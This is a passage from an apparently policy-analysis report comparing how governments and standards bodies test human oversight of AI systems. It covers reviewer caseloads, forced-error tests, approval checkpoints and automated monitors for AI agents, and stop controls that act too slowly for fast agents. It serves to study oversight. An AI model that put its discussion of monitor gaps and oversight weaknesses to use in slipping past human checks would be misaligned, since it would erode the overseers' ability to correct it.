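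Criterion 98, on explanations, requires agencies to test whether the target audience can understand the system's outputs, using diverse test subjects who represent that audience. The drafters could have required a similar test for oversight, such as one in which representative officers try to detect and correct known errors.

The logging requirement has a similar gap. Under criterion 100, agencies verify that the system records its warnings and errors, along with relevant changes to the system, who made them and when. The list doesn't include whether an officer accepted or rejected a particular output, which AI Verify's logging check covers. An agency could therefore pass the logging test and still have no data on what its overseers do.

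Even so, requiring agencies to test is a better starting point than requiring them to have a policy, because an auditor can ask to see the test. An agency that tested only a pause button will have to show that it tested nothing else.

### The United Kingdom: testing the handover and equipping the reviewer

The UK has no single equivalent of AI Verify, but two of its documents cover oversight, one focusing on the system and the other on the reviewer.

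*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, the framework from the government's testing community, puts most of its oversight tests under "autonomy", meaning how far a system can operate without people. Testers should push the system outside the conditions it was built for and verify that it defers to a human when it crosses a set threshold. They should also check how it behaves when left unattended for a long time. For AI agents, they should also verify that the human override mechanisms work.

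A handover test could examine a department's system that approves routine grant applications and passes unusual ones to a caseworker. If the testers submit 50 applications that should all trigger a handover and the system passes on 44, they know that the other six would have gone through with no human check. This is a useful measurement of the system, because even an excellent caseworker can't correct a case they never receive. It doesn't measure what the caseworker does with the 44 that arrive.

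The framework also checks for a manual override, an emergency stop and a way to reverse decisions before launch. Each has a metric that the team should be able to calculate, which for reversals is the "undo request rate", the share of AI decisions that people later reverse. But the expected result at this stage is the "ability to measure" these rates, which a team can have before anyone has overridden or reversed a decision.

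The framework comes closest to testing people and AI together in its advice on user trials. One of its example results is that 90% of users completed the task with the AI's help and without errors. This figure would give a department some evidence about oversight only if the trial included cases in which the AI was wrong, because otherwise users who accepted every output would also score well. Either kind of trial would be consistent with the framework, which is explicitly not a checklist and can be adapted by departments.

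The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), starts with the reviewer. In the ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the central control is that reviewers have "appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions". The ICO then lists ways to meet this expectation, several of which deal with problems that a written role definition would miss:

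- Reviewers have a manageable caseload and enough time for each task.
- They can influence senior decision-making, and both their job descriptions and the organisation's reporting lines reflect this.
- The organisation logs each override with the reasons for it.
- If it outsources the reviews, it checks that the contractor carries them out properly and at the right stage.

The bank whose credit officers confirmed every loan recommendation within seconds could give nine Yes answers under AI Verify, but it would struggle to meet the ICO's control. An auditor could divide the officers' working hours by their caseload and see that they had no time to read the files. This would show that they could hardly have caught many errors, though not that they missed any.

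The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if no one had "meaningful" involvement in taking it. A bank that counts it as human review when staff approve decisions without examining them may therefore be making solely automated decisions in law, and so be subject to the restrictions on them.

The ICO also expects a test plan that covers sample sizes, target accuracy rates and acceptable error. This plan doesn't measure oversight, because the human review in that passage is a test of the AI system and the error rates are those of the system's outputs. A bank could report that its model's 97% accuracy is within tolerance and still not know how many of the remaining 3% its officers corrected.

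A second control deals with reviewers whose mistakes can feed back into the system and cause errors it would not otherwise have made. The ICO suggests testing the review process on a sample of decisions and having a way to overturn reviews, for instance if there is "one rogue human reviewer". It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately feeds in misleading information. The ICO's wording is a little muddled, but the aim is to make sure that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

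Mystery shopping is the most direct test in the UK documents of whether a reviewer is paying attention. However, it appears only under "options to consider", while the ICO's expectations include training and caseloads. An organisation can therefore meet those expectations without testing its reviewers this way.

Britain's newer *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) leaves even more to the department. A team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplies the two. For example, it might rate the risk that caseworkers approve wrong recommendations at 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, giving a score of 12. In Canada, a score triggers fixed duties, but the British team compares its 12 with its department's own risk appetite and may decide to avoid, limit, transfer or accept the risk. Two departments with the same score could therefore oversee the same kind of system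 quite differently.

### Singapore's framework for agents: choosing what a person sees

All these criteria are easiest to apply when a system makes one recommendation and a person responds to it. An AI agent may take dozens of actions before it produces anything that looks like a decision, so a government has to consider which actions a person should see.

Singapore's IMDA builds oversight into its 2026 framework for agents through approval checkpoints. An organisation using an agent decides in advance which actions need a person's consent, such as those that are costly or hard to reverse, and lets the agent carry out the rest. This is more specific than AI Verify's human-role check, which a company can pass by declaring that a person is in, over or out of the loop. With an agent, a person may be in the loop only for payments.

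Where a company places checkpoints determines how much work its reviewers have. Suppose its AI travel agent makes 600 bookings a day, each in eight steps, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check a step properly. Checking all 4,800 steps would take 40 hours a day. Checking only the payment step would take five hours, and checking only payments over $1,000 would take half an hour if one in ten is that large.

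The five-hour version looks feasible, but it could tire the reviewer, and the IMDA treats fatigue as a risk in itself. Someone who has approved 400 ordinary hotel bookings is unlikely to read the next one carefully. The half-hour version gives each request a better chance of careful attention, but nobody sees the other 540 payments. A company that adds checkpoints to look more careful can therefore end up with weaker oversight.

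The IMDA's solution for the rest is automated monitoring alongside the human. Software could watch the 540 smaller payments for anything odd, such as two payments for the same room, and alert a person. This is sensible and probably unavoidable at scale, but oversight then depends partly on how accurate the monitor is. If the monitor misses half of the duplicate payments, the reviewer won't hear about those, and if it raises 300 false alarms a day, the reviewer will go back to skimming. The company therefore needs to know the error rates of both the monitor and the person who responds to its alerts.

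The IMDA's advice to audit human oversight regularly is the clearest recommendation in any of the texts to check whether oversight is effective. But the framework is voluntary, and an organisation has to design the audit itself.

Checkpoints also help with accountability, because each approval can carry a person's name. That works less well once agents deal with other companies' agents, since one company's approval log would not settle a dispute over what the agents had arranged. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for what it did. The paper proposes a register that ties each agent to an identified legal person.

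### What a crosswalk can carry over

Governments publish crosswalks partly to help companies that work in several countries avoid preparing their evidence repeatedly. A crosswalk matches items in two frameworks that deal with related subjects, but passing an item in one framework doesn't necessarily mean passing its match in the other.

The 2023 crosswalk between AI Verify and the American framework matches AI Verify's outlier-detection check, now numbered 10.3.3, to the category GOVERN 3. The match is surprising because the Singaporean check concerns a mechanism for spotting unusual inputs, whereas the American category is about prioritising "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing AI risks. One of the category's two items is that a diverse team informs decisions about risk. The other, GOVERN 3.2, covers roles in human oversight.

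The match between 10.3.3 and GOVERN 3 has some basis, because an outlier warning helps an overseer notice unusual cases and GOVERN 3.2 deals with overseers. But an organisation can meet either one without the other. A bank whose software flags unusual applications could answer Yes to 10.3.3 but have no policy on who reads the flags and a risk team of five people with the same degree, in which case it has done nothing towards GOVERN 3. A bank with a diverse team and clear roles but no detector would have the opposite result.

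A match between two frameworks can also hold in only one direction. AI Verify's check on overrides and the ICO's expectation of an override log would naturally share a row in a crosswalk. A bank that logs every override with the reasons, as the ICO expects, already has the list of overrides that AI Verify calls for, but a bank that prepared only the list for Singapore would still be missing the reasons.

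A company also cannot safely chain matches together. If outlier detection corresponds to GOVERN 3, and GOVERN 3 corresponds to a third country's rule on diverse hiring, it does not follow that an outlier detector is evidence of diverse hiring. The connection weakens a little with each match, so the company would do better to compare the two texts it cares about directly.

A compliance officer who has finished AI Verify can still use a crosswalk to see which American items to read next and which existing documents might help. Crosswalks would be more useful with another column listing the evidence a company would need to add.

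### Who oversees, and on what evidence

The table compares the points in each text that matter most to someone relying on it. The Canadian entry follows the 2023 directive and marks where the 2024 draft differs.

| Source | Who must oversee | With what powers | On what evidence | Must the organisation measure effectiveness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | People whose roles the organisation defines | Left to the organisation; the playbook asks about authority to modify, limit or stop the system | Policies, role definitions and written answers | No. It should assess its oversight processes, by any method |
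| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | A human decision-maker at Levels III and IV | Makes the final decision; the draft adds an explicit power to override | A published questionnaire; the draft adds records of overrides | No |
| Digital Transformation Agency | Not specified in criterion 97 | "Control", undefined | A controllability test | Unclear. A test is compulsory, but it need not involve overseers |
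| *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* | Human operators | Override, stop and reverse | Handover tests and the ability to calculate override and reversal rates | No. It measures the system's side of the handover |
| ICO | Trained, independent reviewers with manageable caseloads | Challenge and override decisions; influence senior staff | Override logs with reasons, reporting lines and test plans | No. Sample tests and mystery shopping are suggestions |
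| IMDA, for AI agents | People assigned to approval checkpoints | Approve or refuse chosen actions | Defined checkpoints, monitoring and audits | Advised through regular audits, but not compulsory |

The texts are largely compatible, so a government could combine Canada's rule for when a person must decide, the ICO's conditions for who that person should be, and Australia's compulsory test. It could also add a method for carrying out the test. This could be as simple as the ICO's mystery shopping, if the organisation had to do it and report the result.

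## The EU's legal requirement for human oversight and the difficulty of testing it

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. However, no finished standard explains how to test whether people can do this. The EU postponed the requirement in July 2026, so it won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

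### What Article 14 requires

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a loan-screening model to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Under the text adopted in 2024, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the bank's overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

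- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret its output correctly
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, such as an override function, and can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review of large loans. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German engineering association, summarises the deployer's further duties under Article 26. The bank must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and must suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise.

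The provider's duty is to make good oversight possible. A software company that supplies a clear manual, a working override and a warning about over-reliance has arguably complied, even if credit officers at a bank using the software approve every recommendation within seconds. An inspector would not find this problem by examining only the software.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, for example when software matches faces from a station's cameras to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But the rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a false match could lead to an arrest or refusal of entry, so the exception could remove the second check where an error does most harm.

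An inspector can easily count two signatures but will find it harder to establish that the two people checked separately. Suppose each reviewer would reject 80 of 100 false matches. If they work independently and their mistakes are unrelated, only about four false matches will get both signatures. If the second reviewer copies the first, 20 will.

### What an inspector can see

The five abilities differ in how much an inspector can check without studying the overseers themselves.

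| Ability | What an inspector can see | What depends on the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Manuals, training records, a monitoring screen | Whether they know where the system tends to fail |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Training slides, an on-screen warning | Whether they still think about it at the 200th file |
| (c) Interpret output | An explanation tool | Whether they read a score of 0.7 as the provider meant it |
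| (d) Disregard, override or reverse | A working override function | Whether they recognise the cases that need it |
| (e) Intervene or stop | A control that halts the system safely | Whether they use it in time |

The stop control is the easiest to inspect, and awareness of automation bias is the hardest, because it is entirely a state of mind. Requiring awareness on its own is also strange. A credit officer might have the awareness described in (b), and be able to define automation bias perfectly, yet still approve every recommendation. A colleague who has never heard the term but checks every payslip would be a better overseer.

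Researchers who have tried to list methods for verifying compliance with the Act have mostly proposed documents and procedures for human oversight. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides methods into controls, such as governance and documentation, and tests, which examine a system's behaviour empirically. All seven of its methods for human agency and oversight are controls, whereas five of its seven for technical robustness are tests. It covers abilities (a) to (c) with a single control, which is to assess whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. That is the right thing to assess, but the paper doesn't specify how.

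### The 2020 list: did the training happen?

The EU first tried to make oversight checkable before the Act, with the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). Organisations using the list first state whether a human is in the loop, on the loop or in command, and can choose more than one. "In command" includes the power to decide not to use the system at all.

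The questions that follow cover several of the abilities that Article 14 later required. They include whether the overseers have "been given specific training on how to exercise oversight" and whether the organisation ensured "a 'stop button' or procedure to safely abort an operation when needed". A separate question covers procedures to prevent over-reliance.

An organisation can answer Yes to the training question from its attendance records, even if nobody learned anything. A Yes to the stop button question is more informative because the button either exists or doesn't. The group seems to have understood the limits of its list, since its members state in a disclaimer that they don't guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. The group meant the questions to encourage "thoughtful reflection", and recommended that people with different expertise answer them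 together. That is a reasonable use of a checklist, but the answers don't give a regulator much to rely on.

### The Spanish guideline: deliberate mistakes

To address automation bias, Spain's AI supervisor recommends a "forced error mode" in a non-binding guideline dated 10 December 2025 (AESIA, 2025). This mode would "generate some erroneous outputs in a controlled and deliberate manner". The provider builds it into the system, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training to see whether its overseers notice the mistakes.

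In one of the guideline's examples, an AI system proposes doses for an insulin pump and a doctor approves them. In forced error mode, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. To pass, the doctor has to notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. This test is much better evidence than a training certificate because it involves the task the doctor will perform.

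AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could harm a patient. This restriction is clearly necessary for insulin, but as a result doctors may know they are being tested and pay more attention than they would at the end of a long shift. A good result is therefore some evidence that doctors can catch errors, but weaker evidence that they usually catch them.

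The guideline lists 32 documents that can help show compliance, most of them manuals, requirements and governance documents. The only one on forced errors is the provider's manual describing the function. None of the 32 records how many planted errors the overseers caught, although AESIA does advise deployers to analyse the overseers' responses. A hospital could therefore assemble all the documents without including that number, which is the most useful one.

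Article 14 leaves the form of oversight open, but AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system. It is wary of reviewing actions only afterwards, because some harm is difficult to reverse. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), similarly says that real-time oversight can be the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in. AESIA also advises that the system record both what it proposed and what the person finally did, which would let an inspector calculate the override rate.

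### The missing standard and the new dates

The most important document for companies will be a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has requested and published in its Official Journal. A high-risk system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025.

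The draft prEN 18229-1 originally covered human oversight, logging and transparency, and VDE still described it that way in February 2026. By May, Part 1 of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covered only logging. The oversight requirements are now in a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, so a company that has prepared for "18229-1" should check which version its advisers meant.

The new draft's contents list, in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, is more promising than ALTAI. One clause is titled "Awareness of automation bias" and the next "Testing for automation bias", so the draft separates testing for the bias from making people aware of it. Other clauses cover overseers' reaction time, overload and the independence of the people who review biometric matches. The draft also has a clause on retrospective review, so it appears to leave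 more room than AESIA does for checks after the event.

The usefulness of the bias test will depend on who takes it. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page by the British standards body, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A provider might therefore test its loan software on 30 people in its own office. The results would help the provider improve the screen design but wouldn't show whether a particular bank's loan officers catch errors under their usual workload.

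The German public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced a temporary shortcut for AI standards. If the enquiry has a positive outcome, they can skip the final vote, in which case they deal with any comments in the next version. If they use the shortcut here, even a good objection to the bias test won't change the first edition.

By 21 October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. The rest were still in development. A provider preparing for Article 14 in December 2026 therefore has a draft to work from, but conforming to it doesn't bring the presumption of compliance.

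The delay is one reason the EU changed the Act's timetable. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start applying. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that the Omnibus also clarifies a grace period for existing systems.

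The Commission had proposed tying the dates to the readiness of the supporting measures. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains that the final text fixed the dates instead. This gives companies a firm deadline, but it could arrive before the oversight standard is ready. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. That seems about right for the testing of oversight, because postponing the dates doesn't settle what counts as effective oversight.

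The Omnibus also softened the related AI literacy duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI literate, but now they only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. A bank can show compliance with a list of courses, without establishing what its staff know. Article 26 separately requires overseers to be competent.

### Checklists or experiments

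An EU standard could rely mainly on documents, as ALTAI does, or on tests such as AESIA's forced errors. Langer and colleagues describe the two as opposite ends of a continuum, from checklists that need few resources but can pass ineffective oversight to experiments that need many. The experiments could also compare designs, for example to find out which kind of explanation helps overseers most.

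Adding items to a checklist doesn't necessarily help, because there is no natural place to stop. A standard could specify the overseer's qualifications, the maximum shift length and the length of breaks, and still leave out whatever causes the next failure.

People trained in psychology or human-computer interaction have to design the experiments and interpret the results, and one study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion. Overseers' jobs also vary. Someone monitoring an autonomous vehicle has to stay alert for long periods, whereas someone reviewing job applications may need training in ethical reasoning, so a study of vehicle monitoring would be of little use to an employer testing oversight of hiring.

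#### Requirements with no agreed right answer

It is easy to establish that an output is wrong if the system misread a date of birth, but much harder to establish that an output is unfair because, as Langer and colleagues point out, fairness has several definitions that an organisation can't satisfy all at once.

Suppose 100 older and 100 younger people apply for jobs, and 20 of the older and 40 of the younger applicants meet the requirements. A system that shortlists exactly those 60 people makes no mistakes about who qualifies, but it selects younger applicants at twice the rate of older ones. A reviewer who leaves the list unchanged passes a test of accuracy but fails a test of equal selection rates. No experiment can settle which test is right, so a regulator or the employer has to choose a definition of fairness before testing begins.

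An assessor can measure automation bias by studying people's behaviour, without measuring their awareness of it. Suppose a credit officer judges 20 loan files without AI and gets 18 right. She then judges 20 equally difficult files, each with a wrong AI recommendation, and gets 12 right. The drop of six is a reasonable estimate of how far the wrong advice misled her. Without the first set of files, the assessor couldn't tell over-reliance from a lack of skill.

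#### How often to repeat a test

Langer and colleagues say it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat a test, and mention system updates and staff changes as possible triggers. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes re-evaluating the oversight protocol whenever the system is updated, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete.

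A rule to retest after every update could take a lot of staff time if followed literally. If a bank has 12 credit officers and each spends five minutes on each of 40 test files, one round takes 40 hours. With monthly updates, that would be 480 hours a year. Retesting only after updates that change the model's recommendations on a fixed set of files would take much less time, and new officers could take the test when they start.

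Small tests are also imprecise. An officer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The bank could use such a test to identify someone who approves everything, but not to tell a good reviewer from a slightly better one.

#### Would a combination work?

Langer and colleagues suggest that checklists and empirical tests could be combined, for example by adding a test when a checklist's results aren't clear enough. They list finding a workable combination among the challenges for the near future.

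Testing only when results are unclear would miss some of the worst cases. The bank with nine honest Yes answers under AI Verify had clear results, but its officers caught none of the model's errors. An assessor following this rule would have had no reason to test the officers. Basing the decision on the severity of the possible harm would be better, because a bank can't lower that by writing better documents.

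Another option is to include test results in the checklist, alongside policies and training. The EDPS has already done much of this in its checklist for EU institutions. One item is regularly injecting simulated anomalies, where this is possible without affecting individuals, and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. Others cover error detection rates and testing operators' decisions without the system's support. The EDPS says the checklist is not a formal compliance tool, and it sets no pass marks.

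AESIA's division of labour could reduce the cost, because the provider would prepare the test cases once and each deployer would run them with its own staff. The results would then come from the workplace where the system is used. However, the provider might plant only errors it already knows about, or ones so easy to find that they make oversight look better than it is. Deployers could reduce this risk by adding a few real mistakes from their own records.

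### The small firm's case for a checklist

The best argument for checklists is that firms need to know whether they have complied. A lender with two credit officers can complete a list of documents and know that it has. If the law requires "effective" oversight without setting a minimum, the lender could run a careful test, find that its officers catch 80% of errors and still not know whether that is enough. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that this uncertainty may be especially hard on small businesses without a compliance department, and could deter some of them from using AI. The EU also cites the delayed standards as one reason compliance has been more burdensome than it expected.

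This is a strong argument for precise requirements, but they don't have to be about documents. A rule could require each officer to take a test with 20 planted errors after every major update, and the lender to record the result and retrain anyone who misses more than five. The lender would know exactly what to do. At five minutes a file, testing two officers on 40 files each would take less than seven hours. The threshold of five would be somewhat arbitrary, and a regulator would need to set different thresholds for loans and insulin.

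Vague requirements can also favour careless firms. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and a firm could defend its choice afterwards as the "best possible" one. A lender that tests its officers and finds they miss a fifth of the errors would then have worse-looking compliance records than a competitor that never tested anyone.

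## What software tests measure and where oversight falls outside them

Government testing software can measure how often an AI system is wrong, whether its errors affect one group more than others, and how easily someone can trick it. The software can also check some of the equipment that overseers use, such as stop controls and logs. It can't measure how well overseers do their job, because no overseer takes part in the tests.

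### AI Verify's tests for conventional models

AI Verify's software toolkit tests models that work with images or tables of data, such as credit-scoring models. As in the 2022 pilot, the tests in its report templates cover only fairness, explainability and robustness, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*. The tester loads a model file and a dataset, and the toolkit runs cases through the model and examines the results.

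To test fairness, the toolkit compares error rates between groups. If the dataset records which past borrowers repaid, the tester can see whether the model would have rejected a larger share of the women who repaid than of the men who repaid. To test robustness, the toolkit measures the model's accuracy on both the original data and altered data. It may blur images or search for changes to tabular data that flip the model's decision.

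For explainability, the toolkit estimates how much each input contributes to a result. One of its methods, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint reward among players. Suppose a credit model gives 50 points to an applicant with neither a high income nor a steady job, 60 for a high income alone, 50 for a steady job alone and 80 for both. SHAP averages the points each fact adds across both orders of adding them. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if second, so its contribution is 20. The job adds nothing if it comes first and 20 if second, so its contribution is 10.

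In this model, a steady job doesn't help an applicant on a low income, but a credit officer who reads "steady job: 10 points" could easily conclude that it helps everyone who applies.

AI Verify has only process checks for human oversight. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report*, on a credit-risk model, marks which principles have technical tests. This is useful because the IMDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence in Singapore* describes AI Verify as using "standardised tests" across principles that include accountability and human agency, so someone who read only that page might think the software measures human oversight.

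### The 2023 review and its objections

In their 2023 review for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon questioned some of the measures in these tools, drawing on the scholarly literature and two case studies, on fairness and explainability. Andrews reports in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, an article for an association of privacy professionals, that they examined 18 tools closely. Of these, 38% included an unsuitable measure, which works out to seven tools. Six of the 18 referred to SHAP or to LIME, which explains one output by fitting a simpler model to similar cases.

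A mention was enough to count towards the 38%. One of the review's examples, a paper from an Indian government think tank, referred to SHAP and LIME only briefly. Andrews describes more than a third of the tools as having "critical flaws", but a passing mention isn't enough to support that claim.

Kaye and Dixon argue that SHAP and LIME, which people typically use to explain a single output, can mislead when used to explain a whole complex model. AI Verify's documentation describes its SHAP test as showing "how features affect overall predictions", which is close to the use they criticised.

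Kaye and Dixon also criticized the four-fifths rule, a 1978 US guideline for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. An assessor divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and a result below 80% is a warning sign. US employment officials have warned against using the rule as the only measure of fairness, and Kaye and Dixon found tools that applied it outside employment and outside the United States.

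A pass under the four-fifths rule can also hide a serious problem. Suppose a hiring tool screens 100 men and 100 women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Applicants the tool recommends | 50 | 42 |
| Qualified applicants it recommends | 45 | 25 |
| Unqualified applicants it recommends | 5 | 17 |

The selection rates are 50% for men and 42% for women. The women's rate is 84% of the men's, so the tool passes. But it recommends 90% of the qualified men and only half of the qualified women, and the unqualified women it recommends bring the women's selection rate up to 42%. AI Verify's comparison of true positive rates, the share of qualified people whom the tool recommends, would reveal the problem.

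Human review can then change the result. If a recruiter removes everyone unqualified from the list, 45 men and 25 women remain, and the ratio drops to about 56%. The software passes the four-fifths rule, but the recruiter's accurate screening makes the hiring process fail it.

Toolmakers have only partly responded. The OECD's catalogue of AI tools had 15 entries that used or referred to SHAP, LIME or the four-fifths rule. Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation agreed with the concerns but couldn't vet every tool. It was working on a way for people to report problems. AI Verify's toolkit offers two other explanation methods, which average a model's behaviour over many cases, but the AI Verify Foundation's tutorial page *7 provide test args* still lists SHAP as a required test for its summary report on classification models.

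These choices can spread from one government to another. *AI Verify technical tests*, from a project at the Dutch interior ministry (MinBZK), lists SHAP among the ready-made tests the project could reuse.

### The starter kit for language-model applications

Applications built on language models, such as customer-service chatbots, need different tests because they answer in free text. The IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is voluntary guidance for testing these applications before launch. The 2025 consultation draft covered four risks, which the AI Verify Foundation listed as hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. Version 1.0, from January 2026, adds bias in decision-making as a fifth risk and renames data disclosure "data leakage".

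The new section on bias takes a more careful approach than relying on a single ratio. It lists ten ways to compare groups, and the IMDA explains that comparing selection rates ignores whether the decisions were correct. The IMDA also advises changing one detail, such as the gender on a CV, to see whether the system's recommendation changes. The four-fifths rule still appears in a case study, where testers applied it to a hiring tool under New York City's rules, a use close to its original purpose.

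#### One test from question to score

A test for inaccuracy shows how the kit works. In one of the IMDA's examples, a shop's chatbot answers a question about returning wireless headphones. The test has five steps:

1. The tester writes the question and an expected answer. Suppose the shop's policy has six points that a complete answer should include.
2. The chatbot replies with a short paragraph.
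3. A person or another language model splits the paragraph into separate claims. Here there are five, including that the customer must return the headphones within 14 days and pay for shipping.
4. A judge, usually a language model, compares each claim with the expected answer. Suppose four are right, but the real deadline is 21 days.
5. The tester calculates two scores. Precision is the share of the chatbot's claims that are right, 4 out of 5, or 80%. Completeness is the share of the expected points that it covers, 4 out of 6, or about 67%.

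The tester repeats this with other questions. The IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. It also recommends having experts check a sample of the judge's work, since a faulty judge can make a good chatbot look bad.

Companies can run the kit's tests through Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's free software. In the foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the tester selects the data disclosure test, chooses the number of prompts and a language model to act as judge, and receives a grade from A to E.

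Unlike AI Verify's process checks, the kit includes pass marks, which each company sets before testing. Litmus, a Singapore government service, uses a default pass mark of 95% safe responses but investigates even a single failure when the stakes are high, as with harmful specialist advice.

#### The proposed international standard

Two testers could still score the same chatbot differently, for example by using different judges. Participants in Singapore's 2025 testing pilot wanted standards that would give the same result whoever ran the test. In April 2026 Singapore proposed one, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind. The standard covers benchmarking, in which testers use a fixed set of questions, and red teaming, in which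 they look for ways to make the system fail.

Government testing frameworks are meant to produce reproducible and comparable results. That suits software, because the same chatbot should get much the same score in Singapore and Berlin. But a good test of human oversight should often give different results in two offices that use the same chatbot, because their staff and workloads differ.

### The reviewer as an assumption

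Human oversight appears in the starter kit as a factor in how a company tests its software. The IMDA treats meaningful oversight as a reason to think harm is less likely, but warns that a high volume of outputs can lead to automation bias and fatigue. A company may also relax a pass mark after testing if it has suitable safeguards later in the process and documents its reasons.

In the kit's hiring example, the right measure depends on whether a person reviews the recommendations. If so, the IMDA suggests that the company can accept more unqualified candidates among the recommendations to miss fewer good ones. This is sensible if the reviewer is good at screening out the unqualified candidates.

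Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are qualified. On a strict setting, the tool recommends 140 of them and 10 unqualified people. On a lenient setting, it recommends 190 qualified people and 160 unqualified ones. If a reviewer removes 150 of those 160, the lenient setting is better, because the final list has 50 more qualified people than the strict list and the same number of unqualified ones. If the reviewer approves everyone, all 160 stay on the list. The company therefore needs to know how many unqualified people the reviewer would catch, and none of the kit's tests measures this.

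### Why a model's score can't stand in for oversight

The quality of oversight depends on the model, the interface, the person and the workplace. The conditions for effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) include the power to influence the outcome, access to the relevant information and self-control. A company can't check any of these by testing a model file. If the interface hid a warning behind a second tab, or a manager doubled the caseload, the model's test scores would stay the same.

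*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) reaches a similar result by analysing the AI Act. It divides Article 14 into 12 requirements. The problems it lists include an unsuitable interface, a poor oversight set-up, and overseers who lack skill or don't understand the system.

A better model can lead to worse results. A bank's credit officers might catch 45 of its model's 60 monthly errors, so that 15 get through. If the bank buys a new model that makes only 30 errors, the officers may come to trust it, skim the files and catch only six, so that 24 get through. A software test would correctly show that the new model makes half as many errors, but 60% more customers would receive a wrong decision.

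### The parts of oversight that software can test

Software can still test the tools that overseers depend on. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) turns requirements of the AI Act into automated tests, including checks on oversight, that a developer runs before every release. Repeating the tests is useful because an update can break a stop control that used to work.

A test of a stop control should also allow for human reaction time. AI agents can choose their next action in milliseconds. If an agent acts every 50 milliseconds and a person needs two seconds to notice a problem and press stop, the agent will take 40 more actions before it stops. The button could pass a test of whether it works and still stop the agent too late to prevent a bad payment. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a system for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, partly addresses this problem by reporting a gap unless overseers can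 disregard, override and reverse an output, each independently and within the time available.

#### Flags on uncertain cases

To check whether a system flags uncertain cases, a tester can give it cases near the cut-off and count the flags. Checking whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy is more informative. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) measured this in language models as a partial substitute for interpretability, using expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

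Suppose a model gives 200 answers. It is 90% confident in 100 of them and gets 70 right, a gap of 20 percentage points. It is 60% confident in the other 100 and gets 60 right, so there is no gap. The calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 10 points. If the system flags every answer below 80% confidence for a reviewer, it flags 40 of the 70 errors and misses the other 30.

#### Complete logs

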